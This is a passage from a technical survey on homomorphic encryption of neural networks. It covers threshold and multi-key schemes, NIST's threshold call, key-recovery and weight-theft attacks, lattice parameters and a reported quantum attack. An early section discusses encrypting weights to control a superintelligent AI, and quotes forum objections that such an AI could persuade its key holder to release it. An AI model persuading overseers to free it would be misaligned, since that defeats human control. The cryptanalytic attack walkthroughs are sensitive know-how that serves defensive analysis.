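If the key is lost, an owner who still has the original weights can encrypt them again. A model that was trained or fine-tuned under encryption may have no other copy, so losing the key would mean losing the model. In the designs by Liu and Zhang, a hardware failure could cause this unless the enclave had saved a recoverable copy of the key. Backups prevent such losses, but someone could steal the key from any of them.

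### Trask's argument for encrypted training

Andrew Trask, writing as iamtrask (2017), argued that encrypting a neural network's weights would let people train valuable AI systems on insecure machines. A thief could copy only ciphertexts, which are useless without the key. The network's predictions would be encrypted too, so the key holder could choose to decrypt individual predictions or the whole network. Trask's tutorial demonstrates this by training small networks, including one that classifies film reviews, with encrypted weights and unencrypted data.

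The argument depends on a secure encryption scheme, which the tutorial doesn't have. Trask chose a simple method, apparently Zhou and Wornell's from *Efficient Homomorphic Encryption on Integer Vectors and Its Applications*, and acknowledged that it might be less secure than the alternatives. A year earlier, *Cryptanalysis of a Homomorphic Encryption Scheme* (Bogos, Gaspoz and Vaudenay, 2016) had described three attacks on Zhou and Wornell's scheme. In one, an attacker recovers the secret key by getting ciphertexts of their choice decrypted. The tutorial's key-switching code adds another weakness by rounding its random errors, which lie between 0 and 1, down to zero. An attacker can then find the key with basic algebra. A current scheme such as CKKS would avoid these problems, and Mihara has used it to train a small network under encryption.

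A more basic problem is that whoever runs the insecure machine can read the training data, the code and the network's layout, and so could run the same training without encryption and get a usable model with a tiny fraction of the computation. Encrypting the weights makes more sense if the training data are encrypted too, or if training starts from secret weights, as when a company fine-tunes its own model.

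Trask is right that stolen ciphertexts are useless without the secret key, provided the scheme is secure. A thief who also took the evaluation keys could run the model but couldn't read its answers. However, the secret key is needed during training, because the measure of the network's error is also encrypted and someone has to decrypt it to find out whether training is working.

The tutorial also presents encryption as a way to control a superintelligent AI, on the mistaken grounds that the outside world would look encrypted to the AI. Homomorphic operations act on the hidden values, so an encrypted network responds to its inputs as an unencrypted one would, apart from small approximation errors. The encryption hides the values only from whoever runs the machine.

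In a discussion of the tutorial *Building Safe A.I* on the forum LessWrong, one reader objected that a superintelligence could probably persuade the key holder to release it. Another pointed out that encrypting an AI's outputs doesn't make it pursue the right goals. A third defended the idea as a way to stop bad actors from altering the AI, but homomorphic encryption doesn't prevent that either. Anyone who can edit the file can change the encrypted weight (123, 63) from 4 to 5 without a key, by adding 50 to the second part.

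Trask's design gives one person the entire key. A month later, Dahl responded with *Private Deep Learning with MPC* (2017), a tutorial on training small networks using three parties instead. It assumes the three don't collude, so nobody has to trust a single key holder.

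## Splitting the secret key, or computing under several keys

Homomorphic encryption offers two ways to avoid having a single key holder. In *threshold encryption*, a group fixed in advance splits one secret key among its members, and a set number of them must cooperate to decrypt anything. In *multi-key encryption*, the model owner and each user create their own keys. The cloud computes on ciphertexts made under different keys, and everyone whose key encrypted an input must help decrypt the result.

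The practical difference between threshold and multi-key encryption is when the joint key is formed, as Mouchet, Troncoso-Pastoriza and colleagues (2021) explain in *Multiparty Homomorphic Encryption from Ring-Learning-with-Errors*. A threshold group fixes its joint key before anyone encrypts. Under multi-key encryption, the joint key depends on whose ciphertexts the cloud combines, so a new user can join at any time.

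### One key in three shares

Suppose the model owner, an auditor and a consumer association agree to guard the secret key together. Each picks a share at random, and the key is the sum of the shares. If they pick 2, 9 and −4, the key is 7, as in the earlier examples, but none of them knows this and no computer ever stores it.

To make a public key, the key holders agree on a public random number, such as 300. Each holder multiplies this number by its share of the key, adds a small error and publishes the result. With errors of 1, −1 and 1, they publish 601, 2,699 and −1,199, which add up to 2,101, or 101 modulo 1000. The pair (300, 101) is an ordinary public key for the secret key 7, because 300 × 7 is 2,100, or 100 modulo 1000, and the errors add 1. The owner can use this public key to encrypt the weights, and users can use it to encrypt their inputs. The cloud then computes on the ciphertexts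 as if there were a single key holder.

The group can make rotation keys in much the same way, since a rearranged copy of the sum is the sum of the rearranged shares. The relinearisation key is harder to make because it contains s², which includes products of different members' shares, such as 2 × 9, that no member can calculate alone. Mouchet and colleagues solve this in two rounds. The members first produce an encryption of s together. Each member then multiplies it by their own share, adds error and publishes the result. The sum of these results encrypts s².

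A group does all this once and can then run any number of computations. Ciphertexts stay the same size however many members there are, though the noise grows somewhat because the summed key has larger entries. Mouchet and colleagues ran a test in which 8,000 parties privately selected one party's input. It took 61.7 seconds and 1.31 MB of traffic per party. They describe their protocols for BFV but also implemented them for CKKS.

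### Decrypting without assembling the key

The ciphertext (123, 63) encrypts the weight 4. To decrypt it, the key holder has to subtract 123 × 7 = 861 from 63. The three members can each contribute a part of that product:

| Member | Share | Share × 123 | Published, with added noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model owner | 2 | 246 | 249 |
| Auditor | 9 | 1,107 | 1,106 |
| Consumer association | −4 | −492 | −488 |
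| Sum | 7 | 861 | 867 |

Without the noise, the products add up to 861, which leaves 202 as before, and 202/50 rounds to 4. With the noise, the result is 196, and 196/50 also rounds to 4. The published numbers are called *partial decryptions*. All of them are needed to decrypt the weight, so even two members working with the cloud cannot read it.

Without the noise, an auditor would publish exactly 1,107, and anyone could divide that by 123, which everyone can see, to get the auditor's share, 9.

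A small error would be enough to hide the share, but the sum of the partial decryptions also leaks information. Whoever adds them up gets 202 rather than 200, and so learns that the ciphertext had an error of 2. That error depends on the values the cloud combined, which may include someone else's weights or inputs. Mouchet and colleagues describe how much a curious recipient could learn from it as an open question. In CKKS, where the error is part of the answer, it can even reveal the secret key.

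The usual remedy, called *smudging*, is to hide the old error by adding much larger new noise. At the 128-bit security level, Mouchet and colleagues draw this noise from a distribution 2⁶⁴ times as wide as the ciphertext error's. The modulus then needs roughly 64 extra bits to keep the message readable, which is more than one level at 40 bits per level. *A Critical Look into Threshold Homomorphic Encryption for Private Average Aggregation* (2026) finds that this noise significantly increases ciphertext size in both BFV and CKKS, even for simple averaging.

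### When some members are away

If decryption requires every share, one member can stop the service by going offline, and permanently losing one share is as bad as losing the whole key.

In a *t-of-n* scheme, any t of the n members can decrypt. To let any two of three members decrypt, a dealer picks a random line whose value at x = 0 is the secret key, such as 7 + 5x for the key 7. The dealer gives the members the line's values at x = 1, 2 and 3, which are 12, 17 and 22. One value reveals nothing about the key, because the slope could be anything. Two values determine the line, so the first two members could calculate the key as 2 × 12 − 17 = 7. They can decrypt without revealing their shares, because the same multipliers work on their partial products: 2 × (12 × 123) − 17 × 123 = 861. For larger thresholds, the dealer uses a curve instead of a line.

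The multipliers, 2 and −1 here, depend on which members take part. If the members know in advance who will take part, each can multiply first and then add its noise. Otherwise, whoever combines the answers has to multiply the noise too, and with many members the multipliers can become enormous. This makes it difficult to let members reply whenever they like.

*Tulva* (Cini, Guimarães and colleagues, 2026) limits this growth by replacing the points 1, 2 and 3 with carefully chosen polynomials. Its main example has 512 members, any 16 of whom can decrypt. Preparing a ciphertext takes 0.5 seconds and requires no secrets, so the cloud could do it. Each member then takes 3.7 milliseconds to compute a partial decryption, and combining the results takes 0.5 milliseconds. The members don't have to be online at the same time. The scheme of Zyskind and colleagues requires all members to exchange messages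 during decryption. Another scheme, Noah's Ark, requires members to prepare together for each decryption unless the threshold is small.

*Tulva* is not yet a solution for encrypted language models. It relies on a trusted dealer to generate the keys and shares, so one party knows the whole secret key at the start. Generating them jointly is possible in principle, but Cini and colleagues leave an efficient method to future work. They also say that CKKS is the only main scheme that needs further steps to work with their decryption procedure, because its results are approximate.

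A lower threshold makes the service more reliable but collusion easier. In the two-of-three example, the auditor and the consumer association could decrypt the model without its owner if the cloud gave them the files. An owner who can't accept this could require their own share for every decryption. For example, the secret key 7 could be split into 2 for the owner and 5 for everyone else, with only the 5 shared out along a line.

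### Sending the answer to one user

Anyone, including an eavesdropper, who collects enough partial decryptions can read the answer, as Chen, Ju and colleagues (2024) point out in *Secure Inference for Vertically Partitioned Data Using Multiparty Homomorphic Encryption*. The members therefore use *collective key switching*, which re-encrypts the result under the user's public key without decrypting it.

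Suppose the user's secret key is 11 and the public key is (40, 441), where 441 is 40 × 11 plus an error of 1. Each member hides its partial product behind a random multiple of this public key. With multiples of 1, 1 and −1, and leaving out the smudging noise, they send:

| Member | First part | Second part |
|---|---|---|
| Model owner | 40 | 441 − 246 = 195 |
| Auditor | 40 | 441 − 1,107 = −666 |
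| Consumer association | −40 | −441 + 492 = 51 |

The cloud adds up each column and adds 63 to the second total, which gives (40, −357), or (40, 643) modulo 1000. Neither the cloud nor any single member can read this ciphertext. The user computes 643 − 40 × 11 = 203, then divides by 50 and rounds to get 4.

The members convert one result at a time, so the cloud isn't given the kind of switching key used in proxy re-encryption, from which a user could extract the secret key. The user only has to publish a public key and can fetch the answer later, but the members have to help convert every answer.

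### Refreshing ciphertexts together

A group that shares the key can also replace ordinary bootstrapping with an exchange of messages. Suppose the exhausted ciphertext encrypts 4, and values wrap around at 20, as in the earlier BFV example. The members pick secret random numbers, say 3, 8 and 5. Each member subtracts its number inside its partial decryption and also sends the cloud a fresh encryption of that number.

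The cloud adds up the partial decryptions and gets 4 − 16 = −12, or 8 modulo 20. It learns nothing about the encrypted value from this, because the three numbers are random. It then adds 8 to the sum of the fresh ciphertexts, which encrypt 16 in total. The result has little noise and encrypts 24, which is 4 modulo 20. CKKS values don't wrap around in the same way, so the random numbers in CKKS have to be much larger than the values they hide.

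This takes one round of messages, uses no levels and doesn't require approximating the remainder function. The three model providers in the test by Intoci and colleagues refreshed their ciphertexts this way. The weights and inputs stay secret as long as one provider is honest.

Collective refreshes require a lot of network traffic. Each member sends two polynomials per refresh, together about the size of a ciphertext, or 13.1 MB with the 800-bit modulus used earlier. Running Llama 3 8B on a 128-token prompt took 5,890 ordinary bootstraps. The same number of collective refreshes would require each member to send 77 GB, which would take 82 minutes at the long-distance speed of 15.6 MB per second. A B200 GPU bootstraps a ciphertext in 14.5 milliseconds, and to match that speed each member would need a connection of about 900 MB per second.

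That comparison is a little unfair to the collective method, which restores every level, so the cloud would need fewer refreshes. Even so, the method seems to make sense only if the members have machines in the same data centre or the cloud has no GPUs. Putting all the members' machines in the untrusted cloud's own data centre would defeat the purpose of splitting the key.

### Measured costs and the problem of new users

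Chen, Ju and colleagues measured threshold CKKS with three clients, each holding part of one image of a handwritten digit. A server ran a network with only 1,198 weights on the combined image.

| Step | Time | Traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Generating the keys, once | 54.5 s | 2,988 MB |
| Inference with readable weights | 30.6 s | 154 MB |
| Inference with encrypted weights | 32.0 s | 154 MB |
| Joint decryption | 7.3 s | 308 MB |

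Encrypting the weights added only 4% to the running time, but the network was too small for this to be good evidence about large ones. Key generation and decryption times grew in proportion to the number of clients, which ranged from 2 to 14, while inference time did not.

In this design only the clients hold shares. If all of them colluded and obtained the server's files, they could decrypt the model. A model owner who doesn't trust the clients as a group would need a share too.

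Splitting the secret key between the model's owner and the user seems to suit a commercial service, since neither could then decrypt anything alone. But every new user needs a new joint key and therefore a separate encrypted copy of the model, just as when users hold the whole key. *Collaborative Homomorphic Computation on Data Encrypted under Multiple Keys* (2019) makes the same objection. A thousand copies at 3.2 TB each would need 3,200 TB of storage.

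A standing group such as the owner, the auditor and the consumer association needs only one copy, because all users encrypt their inputs under the same public key. The users then have to accept a group that somebody else chose and trust that its members won't all collude against them.

### Several keys in one ciphertext

With multi-key encryption, the owner encrypts the model once, using only their own key, and each user encrypts inputs under a separate key. Suppose the owner's secret key is 7 and a user's is 11. The owner's ciphertext (123, 63) encrypts the weight 4, and the user's ciphertext (200, 351) encrypts the input 3.

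The cloud first inserts a zero into each ciphertext in the position for the other party's key, so the weight becomes (123, 0, 63) and the input becomes (0, 200, 351). It then adds them to get (123, 200, 414). Decrypting the sum takes both keys. The result is 414 − 7 × 123 − 11 × 200 = −2,647, or 353 modulo 1000, and 353/50 rounds to 7, the sum of 4 and 3. The owner computes 7 × 123 and the user computes 11 × 200, and each adds noise before sharing the product, so neither has to reveal a key.

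A ciphertext that involves k parties has k + 1 parts, whereas a threshold ciphertext always has two. Multiplication is a bigger problem, because the product of two such ciphertexts contains a term with 7 × 11, and neither party alone can make an evaluation key for it. In *Efficient Multi-Key Homomorphic Encryption with Packed Ciphertexts*, Chen, Dai and colleagues (2019) showed how the cloud can handle this term by combining one party's evaluation key with the other's public key. The owner and the user never have to contact each other to set this up, but both must build their keys from the same public random numbers.

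They timed CKKS operations on a laptop with N = 16,384:

| Keys involved | Multiplication and relinearisation | Rotation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59 ms | 24 ms |
| 2 | 165 ms | 49 ms |
| 4 | 521 ms | 95 ms |
| 8 | 1,845 ms | 193 ms |

The times depend only on the keys involved in a computation. A service with a million customers would still use two keys per request, the owner's and one user's. With two keys, multiplications take 2.8 times as long as with one, and rotations take about twice as long. The cloud also has to store the owner's evaluation keys along with each user's.

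Chen, Dai and colleagues tested this with a network that classifies handwritten digits and has about 55,000 weights in one convolutional and two fully connected layers. The owner encrypted the model in 0.24 seconds, which produced 18.5 MB of ciphertexts, and the user encrypted an image in 0.03 seconds. The network then took 1.8 seconds to classify the image on a single processor thread. Its accuracy was 98.4%, the same as without encryption. They don't give a time for the same network under one key, but the ratios above suggest somewhat less than a second.

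Among the systems they compare with theirs, Gazelle took 0.03 seconds, but it requires the owner and the user to stay online and do part of the computation. The system of Jiang and colleagues leaves the only secret key with a third party. These systems ran different networks, so their times are only roughly comparable.

The digit network uses six levels and no bootstrapping. Chen, Dai and colleagues also describe how to bootstrap a multi-key ciphertext, which a language model would need, but give no timings. Bootstrapping consists largely of rotations and multiplications, so it would probably take two to three times as long with two keys as with one.

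The two approaches can also be combined. The survey *Computing Blindfolded on Data Homomorphically Encrypted under Multiple Keys* (Aloufi, Hu and colleagues, 2020) includes hybrid schemes in which a fixed group can share one threshold key while outsiders join with their own keys. Mouchet and colleagues suggest this for organisations that train a model together and then offer predictions to others. The model's key counts as one key however many organisations share it, so a request from a single user would involve only two keys.

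### A leak in the partial decryptions

In the example above, the owner's partial decryption is 7 × 123 = 861. The cloud still has the weight's original ciphertext, (123, 63), so it can subtract 861 from 63 to get 202 modulo 1000 and read the weight, 4, although the owner meant to help reveal only the sum, 7. Smudging doesn't prevent this, because the noise has to stay small enough for the message to be recovered.

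In *Secure Multi-Key Homomorphic Encryption with Application to Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning* (2025), Wu, Sun and colleagues identified this kind of leak in the scheme of Chen, Dai and colleagues and in a 2023 successor. They attribute it to the way the cloud extends the ciphertexts, which leaves each party's part recognisable. Threshold encryption doesn't have this problem because each member's partial decryption removes only a fraction of the mask.

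To fix this, they have each party supply an encrypted random number along with its data. The cloud uses these numbers to mask the extended ciphertext, and the masks cancel only when all the parties' partial decryptions are combined. In a federated learning test with CKKS, this less than doubled the running time and traffic.

The simple subtraction works best on sums, as in federated averaging. In a neural network, multiplications mix the parts of the ciphertexts, so the owner's partial decryption of a genuine answer doesn't match any stored weight. But that protection depends on the cloud submitting a genuine answer.

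### Passing off weights as an answer

Chen, Dai and colleagues assume a semi-honest cloud. Sperling and Kulkarni (2025), in *SONNI*, show how much depends on that assumption. In their *Silver Platter attack*, a dishonest cloud works with a user to steal the model:

1. The user sends an encrypted input as usual.
2. The cloud ignores it. It takes a ciphertext of the owner's weights and converts it into one that looks like a result under both keys, for example by adding encryptions of zero.
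3. The owner, who can't distinguish this from a real answer, supplies a partial decryption.
4. The user completes the decryption and reads the weights.

The cloud's staff could sign up as users. With 32,768 weights in each ciphertext, they could copy a model with 8 billion weights in about 244,000 requests. The owner could limit requests per user, but the staff could open many accounts. The owner also can't decrypt each result to check it, because the answer belongs to the user.

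The same trick would work against a threshold group, because the members can't see what they are decrypting either. Sperling and Kulkarni note that threshold schemes don't check that the cloud computed the right value.

To solve this, they hide secret test values among the slots. The user's encrypted input goes first to the owner, who adds the test values and shuffles the slots. The owner also shuffles the weights to match and adds weights for a test function. The cloud then computes the user's answer in some slots and the test results in others, without knowing which are which.

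The owner then multiplies the encrypted result by random numbers before helping to decrypt it, so the user at first sees only scrambled values. The user rounds the scrambled test results to remove the small CKKS errors, then sends back a hash (a short fingerprint) of them. If the hash matches the owner's calculation, the owner reveals the random numbers and the user can recover the answer. If the cloud has filled the slots with weights, the test results are wrong and the owner stops.

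A cloud that hides one stolen weight in a result escapes detection if it avoids the test slots. With d ordinary slots and m test slots, the chance of stealing k weights unnoticed is at most about (d/(d + m))ᵏ. If 2 of 1,024 slots hold tests, the cloud has a 99.8% chance of stealing any one weight unnoticed, but a 1.5 × 10⁻²⁸ chance of stealing 32,768 weights one at a time.

The tests are therefore good at preventing wholesale copying but poor at protecting a few valuable weights. With 32 test slots, the cloud has a 72% chance of stealing ten weights. Reducing that chance to below 0.1% takes 512 test slots, which fill half the ciphertext.

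Losing two slots in 1,024 is negligible, but the method has other drawbacks. It uses extra levels, and the owner has to process every request twice. When a test fails, the owner can't tell whether the cloud or the user cheated. The most serious drawback for a language model is that the cloud can't use rotations on the shuffled slots, which rules out the diagonal method and most other efficient matrix products. For now, an owner of a large encrypted model has no practical defence of this kind.

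### Comparing the arrangements

This table assumes that the cloud submits only genuine answers for decryption. The second column lists whose help the cloud would need to read the weights or the user's input.

| Arrangement | Who would have to collude with the cloud | Who must be online for each answer | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| One independent key holder | That holder | That holder | Everyone has to trust one party |
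| Key split between the owner and each user | Both of them | Both of them | A separate encrypted model for every user |
| Fixed group, all members needed | All members | All members | Traffic, and a lost share locks everything |
| Fixed group, any t members | Any t members | Any t members, in some schemes at different times | More noise and a harder key setup |
| Separate keys for the owner and each user | The owner to read the weights, the user to read the input | Both of them | Multiplications 2.8 times as slow, rotations twice as slow |

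In theory, separate keys suit a commercial model best. The user can't decrypt the weights even with the cloud's files, the owner can't decrypt the questions, and one encrypted copy serves everyone. But the owner has to answer a decryption request for every result, so even with a rented cloud, the owner must run a reliable server and keep a key on it that decrypts the whole model.

### NIST's work on threshold schemes

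There is no official standard for threshold homomorphic encryption. In January 2026, the US standards agency NIST issued its *First Call for Multi-Party Threshold Schemes*, which asks cryptographers to submit designs. NIST (2026) says it aims to create a public body of reference material, so a submission is a long way from an approved standard. Most of the call concerns simpler tasks, such as digital signatures, but it also includes fully homomorphic encryption.

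Each team has to present a preview before submitting a full package, which includes a specification, open-source software, test results and notes on patents. NIST planned three rounds of previews in January, April and June, followed by the packages in October, according to *Threshold Call, Previews, Workshop* by Brandao (2026), one of the organisers. The last preview talks took place only in mid-October, and in late November NIST had still not confirmed the deadlines for the packages.

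The three rounds produced 60 previews, five of them in the fully homomorphic encryption category: PANTHERIA, Kryptallage, MOZI, *Tulva* and an entry from Zama. NIST lists possible patent claims on PANTHERIA and Zama's entry.

Brandao (2025) explained in *FHE category (S5) in the Threshold Call* that submissions in this category must resist members who actively cheat, but may assume that the ciphertext to be decrypted was honestly produced. A scheme could therefore meet NIST's requirements and still decrypt a model's weights for a cloud that submits the encrypted weights as if they were an answer.

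## Attacks on the key and on the mathematics beneath it

A cloud that returns encrypted weights as if they were answers can steal them only one ciphertext at a time, but with the secret key it could decrypt the whole model. It might calculate the key from decrypted results or find it by solving the mathematical problem that protects it.

### What the standard guarantee covers

The standard guarantee, *IND-CPA* (indistinguishability under chosen-plaintext attack), is defined as a game. The attacker has the public key and so can encrypt anything. They choose two messages, such as two possible values of a weight, and receive an encryption of one, picked at random. The scheme meets the guarantee if no feasible attack identifies the encrypted message noticeably more often than random guessing would.

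The attacker in this game never sees a decrypted result, but a service has to give its users results. Bossuat and colleagues describe three stronger guarantees, which cover attackers who see some decryptions:

| Guarantee | What the attacker can get decrypted | Can homomorphic schemes provide it? |
|---|---|---|
| IND-CPA | Nothing | Yes |
| IND-CPA-D | Properly computed ciphertexts whose contents the attacker already knows | Yes, with extra precautions |
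| IND-CCA1 | Any ciphertext, but only before receiving the test ciphertext | In theory, but not yet in practice |
| IND-CCA2 | Any ciphertext except the test ciphertext itself | No |

Homomorphic encryption cannot be IND-CCA2 secure because an attacker can add an encryption of zero to the challenge ciphertext. This gives a different ciphertext of the same message, which IND-CCA2 allows the attacker to have decrypted.

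In CKKS, an attacker can learn something from decrypting a message they already know, because the decrypted value also contains the error.

### A decrypted answer can reveal the key

Li and Micciancio showed in 2021 that CKKS in its original form doesn't provide IND-CPA-D. The small example from earlier shows why. The ciphertext (123, 63) encrypts 4 with an error of 2, under the key 7 and a scaling factor of 50. The key holder removes the mask, gets 202, divides by 50 and reports 4.04.

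An attacker who has the ciphertext and sees the answer can multiply 4.04 by 50 to get 202. Subtracting this from 63 gives −139, or 861 modulo 1000. That is 123 times the key, with no error left to hide it. Since 123 × 187 is 1 modulo 1000, the attacker multiplies 861 by 187 and gets 161,007, which is 7 modulo 1000, so the key is 7.

If the key holder had reported only the rounded value 4, the attacker would have subtracted 200 instead of 202, and the same steps would have given 381 instead of 7. In a real ciphertext the mask and the key are polynomials, and the same kind of division gives all N coefficients of the key, so a single answer can reveal the whole key.

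The attacker only has to know a ciphertext and its exact decrypted value, so a semi-honest cloud could carry out this attack while still following the protocol. For example, if the model owner holds the secret key and decrypts answers for users, a cloud employee with an ordinary user account could use an answer and its ciphertext on the server to calculate the key, then decrypt the stored weights.

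If users hold their own keys and keep their answers private, the cloud doesn't have the decrypted results it needs to recover a key. Federated learning is less safe because participants who decrypt an averaged model and publish it at full precision might let the server recover the key to all their earlier uploads.

### Hiding the error

The usual defence in CKKS is *noise flooding*, which adds noise to the finished result, as in smudging, before anyone sees it. If the noise in the example is 5, the user reads 4.14, and the attacker's calculation gives 72 instead of 7. Small amounts of noise only slow the attacker down, because an attacker who gets the same value decrypted many times can average the noise away. A security proof requires noise vastly larger than the error.

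Adding noise reduces precision. One sample setting for CKKS with bootstrapping gives results accurate to 15.9 bits, an average error of about 1 in 61,000. Adding noise 1,000 times as large as the error would leave only about six bits, or an error of 1 in 61. To recover the lost precision, the designer has to use a larger scaling factor throughout the computation, which leaves fewer levels for a given modulus. The OpenFHE library adds a little noise by default, in case someone shares a result by accident.

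The key holder also has to know how large the error is, which is easy to underestimate. Adding 100 unrelated ciphertexts typically makes the error only ten times as large, because the errors partly cancel, but adding 100 copies of one ciphertext makes it 100 times as large. Noise chosen for the first case would be ten times too small for the second. Bossuat and colleagues cite several attacks from 2024 on versions of these schemes with proofs of IND-CPA-D security.

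Other 2024 attacks target exact schemes such as BFV and TFHE, whose results normally contain no error. They exploit the rare cases in which decryption gives a wrong answer. Suppose values wrap around at 20 and the attacker knows that (123, 63) encrypts 4. If the attacker has the cloud multiply it by 12, the error grows to 24 and the key holder gets the correct answer, 8. If the cloud multiplies it by 13, the error grows to 26 and the key holder gets 13 instead of 12.

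The attacker now knows that 12 times the error is less than 25 and 13 times the error is more. The error must therefore be 2, and the attacker can calculate the key as before.

Designers of exact schemes prevent this by making wrong answers extremely unlikely. The chance of an error in one bootstrap ranges from 2⁻⁴⁰ to 2⁻²²⁰ in the sample settings that Bossuat and colleagues list for TFHE and its relative DM. At 2⁻⁴⁰, a service that ran a billion bootstraps would have about a 0.1% chance of at least one error. Zama (2026) gives security proofs of both IND-CPA and a form of IND-CPA-D for its submission to NIST's call for threshold schemes.

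Alexandru, Al Badawi and colleagues proposed an application-specific definition of security in 2024. The developer states in advance which computations the system will run and how large the inputs can be, then chooses the noise and other settings to match. The security guarantee applies only to those computations and input sizes.

A language model seems well suited to this, because the cloud performs the same operations for every prompt of a given length. The limits on values are harder to guarantee. Fan and colleagues chose the intervals for Llama's polynomials by measuring values on sample text, and an attacker could look for prompts that push values outside those intervals.

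### Ciphertexts that the cloud makes up

All these defences depend on the cloud asking the key holder to decrypt only genuine results. A dishonest cloud can get the key much more easily by submitting the pair (950, 0), for which the key holder computes 0 − 950 × 7 = −6,650, or 350 modulo 1000. Dividing by 50 gives 7, the secret key.

A key holder might notice a zero in the second position, so the cloud can disguise the request by adding an encryption of zero. The earlier ciphertext (73, 863) is an example. The cloud could make it without knowing the key, and it looks like any other ciphertext but also decrypts to 7. In a full-size scheme, one such request can return every coefficient of the key.

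The cloud could also submit parts of the evaluation keys, since they contain encrypted information about the secret key. This is one reason IND-CCA1 is so hard to achieve. According to Bossuat and colleagues, most approaches to achieving it would require the key holder never to share encrypted key material, but all modern fully homomorphic schemes depend on sharing such material.

The consequences depend on who reads the answers. If the owner, an enclave or a threshold group decrypts results for the public, a dishonest cloud operator needs only a user account and a few answers to recover the key. The Silver Platter attack would take about 244,000 requests to copy a model with 8 billion weights, so the owner might notice it. Nobody would notice a single request aimed at the key, and a limit on requests per user would not prevent it.

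A user who decrypts their own answers doesn't have this problem as long as the cloud never learns the decrypted results. But even a complaint that an answer was nonsense gives the cloud some information, and software that automatically retries failed requests could send the same signal thousands of times.

A key holder can reveal less of the key in each answer by returning less information. Llama 3 has about 128,000 possible tokens, so an answer containing only one token reveals at most 17 bits. A key with 65,536 entries of −1, 0 or 1 contains about 104,000 bits, so the cloud would need roughly 6,000 answers to obtain the whole key, or fewer if it could calculate the rest from the part it had. A key holder that returned the scores for all tokens could reveal the key in one answer.

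Returning only the token also hides the small error that Li and Micciancio's attack needs, because the error usually doesn't change which token scores highest. If the top two scores are almost equal, the error can determine which token is returned, so some information may still leak.

### Leaks from the machine that uses the key

Bossuat and colleagues cite several side-channel attacks on homomorphic encryption software, including one on the SEAL library that needs only a single measurement. Leaking even a little information about the key or the errors makes the attacker's remaining calculation easier.

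The cloud's computation is a poor target because it uses no secret key and performs the same steps whatever the ciphertexts contain. The risk arises on machines that generate keys, encrypt or decrypt. A model owner can keep these machines in its own building, where the cloud operator has no access to them. In Liu and Zhang's design, however, an enclave decrypts results on the cloud's server, where the operator can time every request and attach measuring equipment.

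### Choosing N and the modulus

Even if the key holder never reveals anything, the cloud has the public key and can try to compute the secret key from it. The usual standard is 128-bit security, which means the best known attack takes at least about as much computation as trying all the keys of a 128-bit cipher.

Bossuat and colleagues calculated the largest safe modulus for each N with the Lattice Estimator, an open-source program that estimates the running time of known attacks. This table gives the length of the modulus in bits, for keys with entries of −1, 0 and 1 and errors with a standard deviation of 3.19:

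| N | 128-bit security | 192-bit security | 256-bit security |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16,384 | 430 | 297 | 230 |
| 32,768 | 868 | 597 | 462 |
| 65,536 | 1,747 | 1,199 | 929 |
| 131,072 | 3,523 | 2,411 | 1,866 |

A designer works out how many levels the computation needs, adds up the bits for those levels and for key switching, and picks the smallest N that allows the total. One sample setting for bootstrapping uses a 1,691-bit modulus, so it needs N = 65,536. Bootstrapping takes 19 of its levels and leaves six for the model. At 192-bit security, the same modulus would need N = 131,072, and each operation would take more than twice as long.

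Each ciphertext would then be twice as large but have twice as many slots, so the encrypted model would take up about as much storage as before if its owner could fill all the slots.

These limits can change as attacks improve, and Bossuat and colleagues consider an earlier community table, from 2019, somewhat outdated for that reason. The versions of the OpenFHE and SEAL libraries that the group examined still took their limits from it. Another library, Lattigo, checked that a user's settings would work but not that they were secure. Developers can therefore choose weak settings without knowing it, and several of the encrypted networks described earlier fell short of the 128-bit standard.

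The tables also leave out the sparse keys that many bootstrapping implementations use, because some attacks on them are missing from the Lattice Estimator. Researchers have trained transformers to recover sparse keys at sizes up to 1,024 with relatively large moduli, but it isn't clear whether these attacks would work on the settings used for homomorphic encryption.

Bossuat and colleagues wrote the guidelines to support a standard that ISO and IEC were still preparing. A standard would give developers agreed settings, but those settings would be based on the same estimates of known attacks.

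The estimates assume that attackers can't exploit the regular structure that polynomials give to the problem, so that attacking CKKS is as hard as attacking the same problem without that structure. They also assume that quantum computers offer little advantage. Bossuat and colleagues dropped their separate quantum tables and cited an argument that quantum algorithms "can effectively be ignored when setting parameters".

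### The quantum attack of November 2026

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic published a quantum algorithm, discovered by one of its internal Claude models, that weakens both assumptions. It applies to *structured lattices*. A lattice is a regular grid of points in many dimensions, and finding a secret key is equivalent to finding a particular point close to another one. When the key consists of polynomials, the grid has extra symmetry, which the algorithm exploits.

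CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a panel of cryptographers called the Cryptography Incident Review Group, gives the running time as roughly

n^(poly(k)·log n).

Here n is the ring degree, written N in CKKS. The rank k is the number of polynomials in the key, and poly(k) is some polynomial in k. For a fixed rank, the time is *quasi-polynomial*, meaning it grows faster than any fixed power of n but far more slowly than an exponential such as 2ⁿ.

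The attack is far from practical. The panel studied its effect on the US standards ML-KEM, which sets up encrypted connections, and ML-DSA, which signs documents and software. Even under assumptions that favour the attacker, the attack would need far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations to break their smallest versions. Older attacks need vastly less computation and are still impractical.

*An AI-found attack on lattice cryptography and the NSA's call* (2026) reports an estimate by the internet company Cloudflare that the algorithm would need at least billions of error-corrected qubits, the basic units of a quantum computer. Current machines have thousands of qubits.

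CIRG expects improvements soon, but says it is an open question whether they will make real systems easier to break. It also reports that Anthropic found no better classical attack (one that runs on ordinary computers) on any mainstream lattice system, and no better quantum attack on unstructured lattices.

### Why CKKS is in a different position

ML-KEM and ML-DSA keep the ring degree at 256 and gain security by adding polynomials to the key. The new algorithm's advantage grows with the ring degree, so it doesn't grow at these standards' higher security levels. Ryan (2026) explains in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* that the attack needs an extremely large degree, whereas the standards use degrees of 256 to 1,024.

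In CKKS, by contrast, the key is a single polynomial, so the rank is 1. Encrypted language models use degrees of about 32,768 to 131,072. A designer who wants more security without giving up levels has to increase the degree, and the new algorithm has its advantage at high degrees.

No published estimate appears to apply the attack to CKKS. Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, writes that it would take resources "of astronomical proportions" to threaten deployed systems. She co-founded Duality Technologies, which sells homomorphic encryption products, but her assessment covers deployed lattice systems in general. Any more specific estimate for CKKS has to be inferred from the formula.

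If the running time were exactly N raised to the power log₂ N, it would be 2²⁵⁶ operations at N = 65,536, and doubling N would raise it only to 2²⁸⁹. Doubling N helps far more against the attacks in the Lattice Estimator. With a modulus of about 1,750 bits, it raises security from 128 bits to more than 256.

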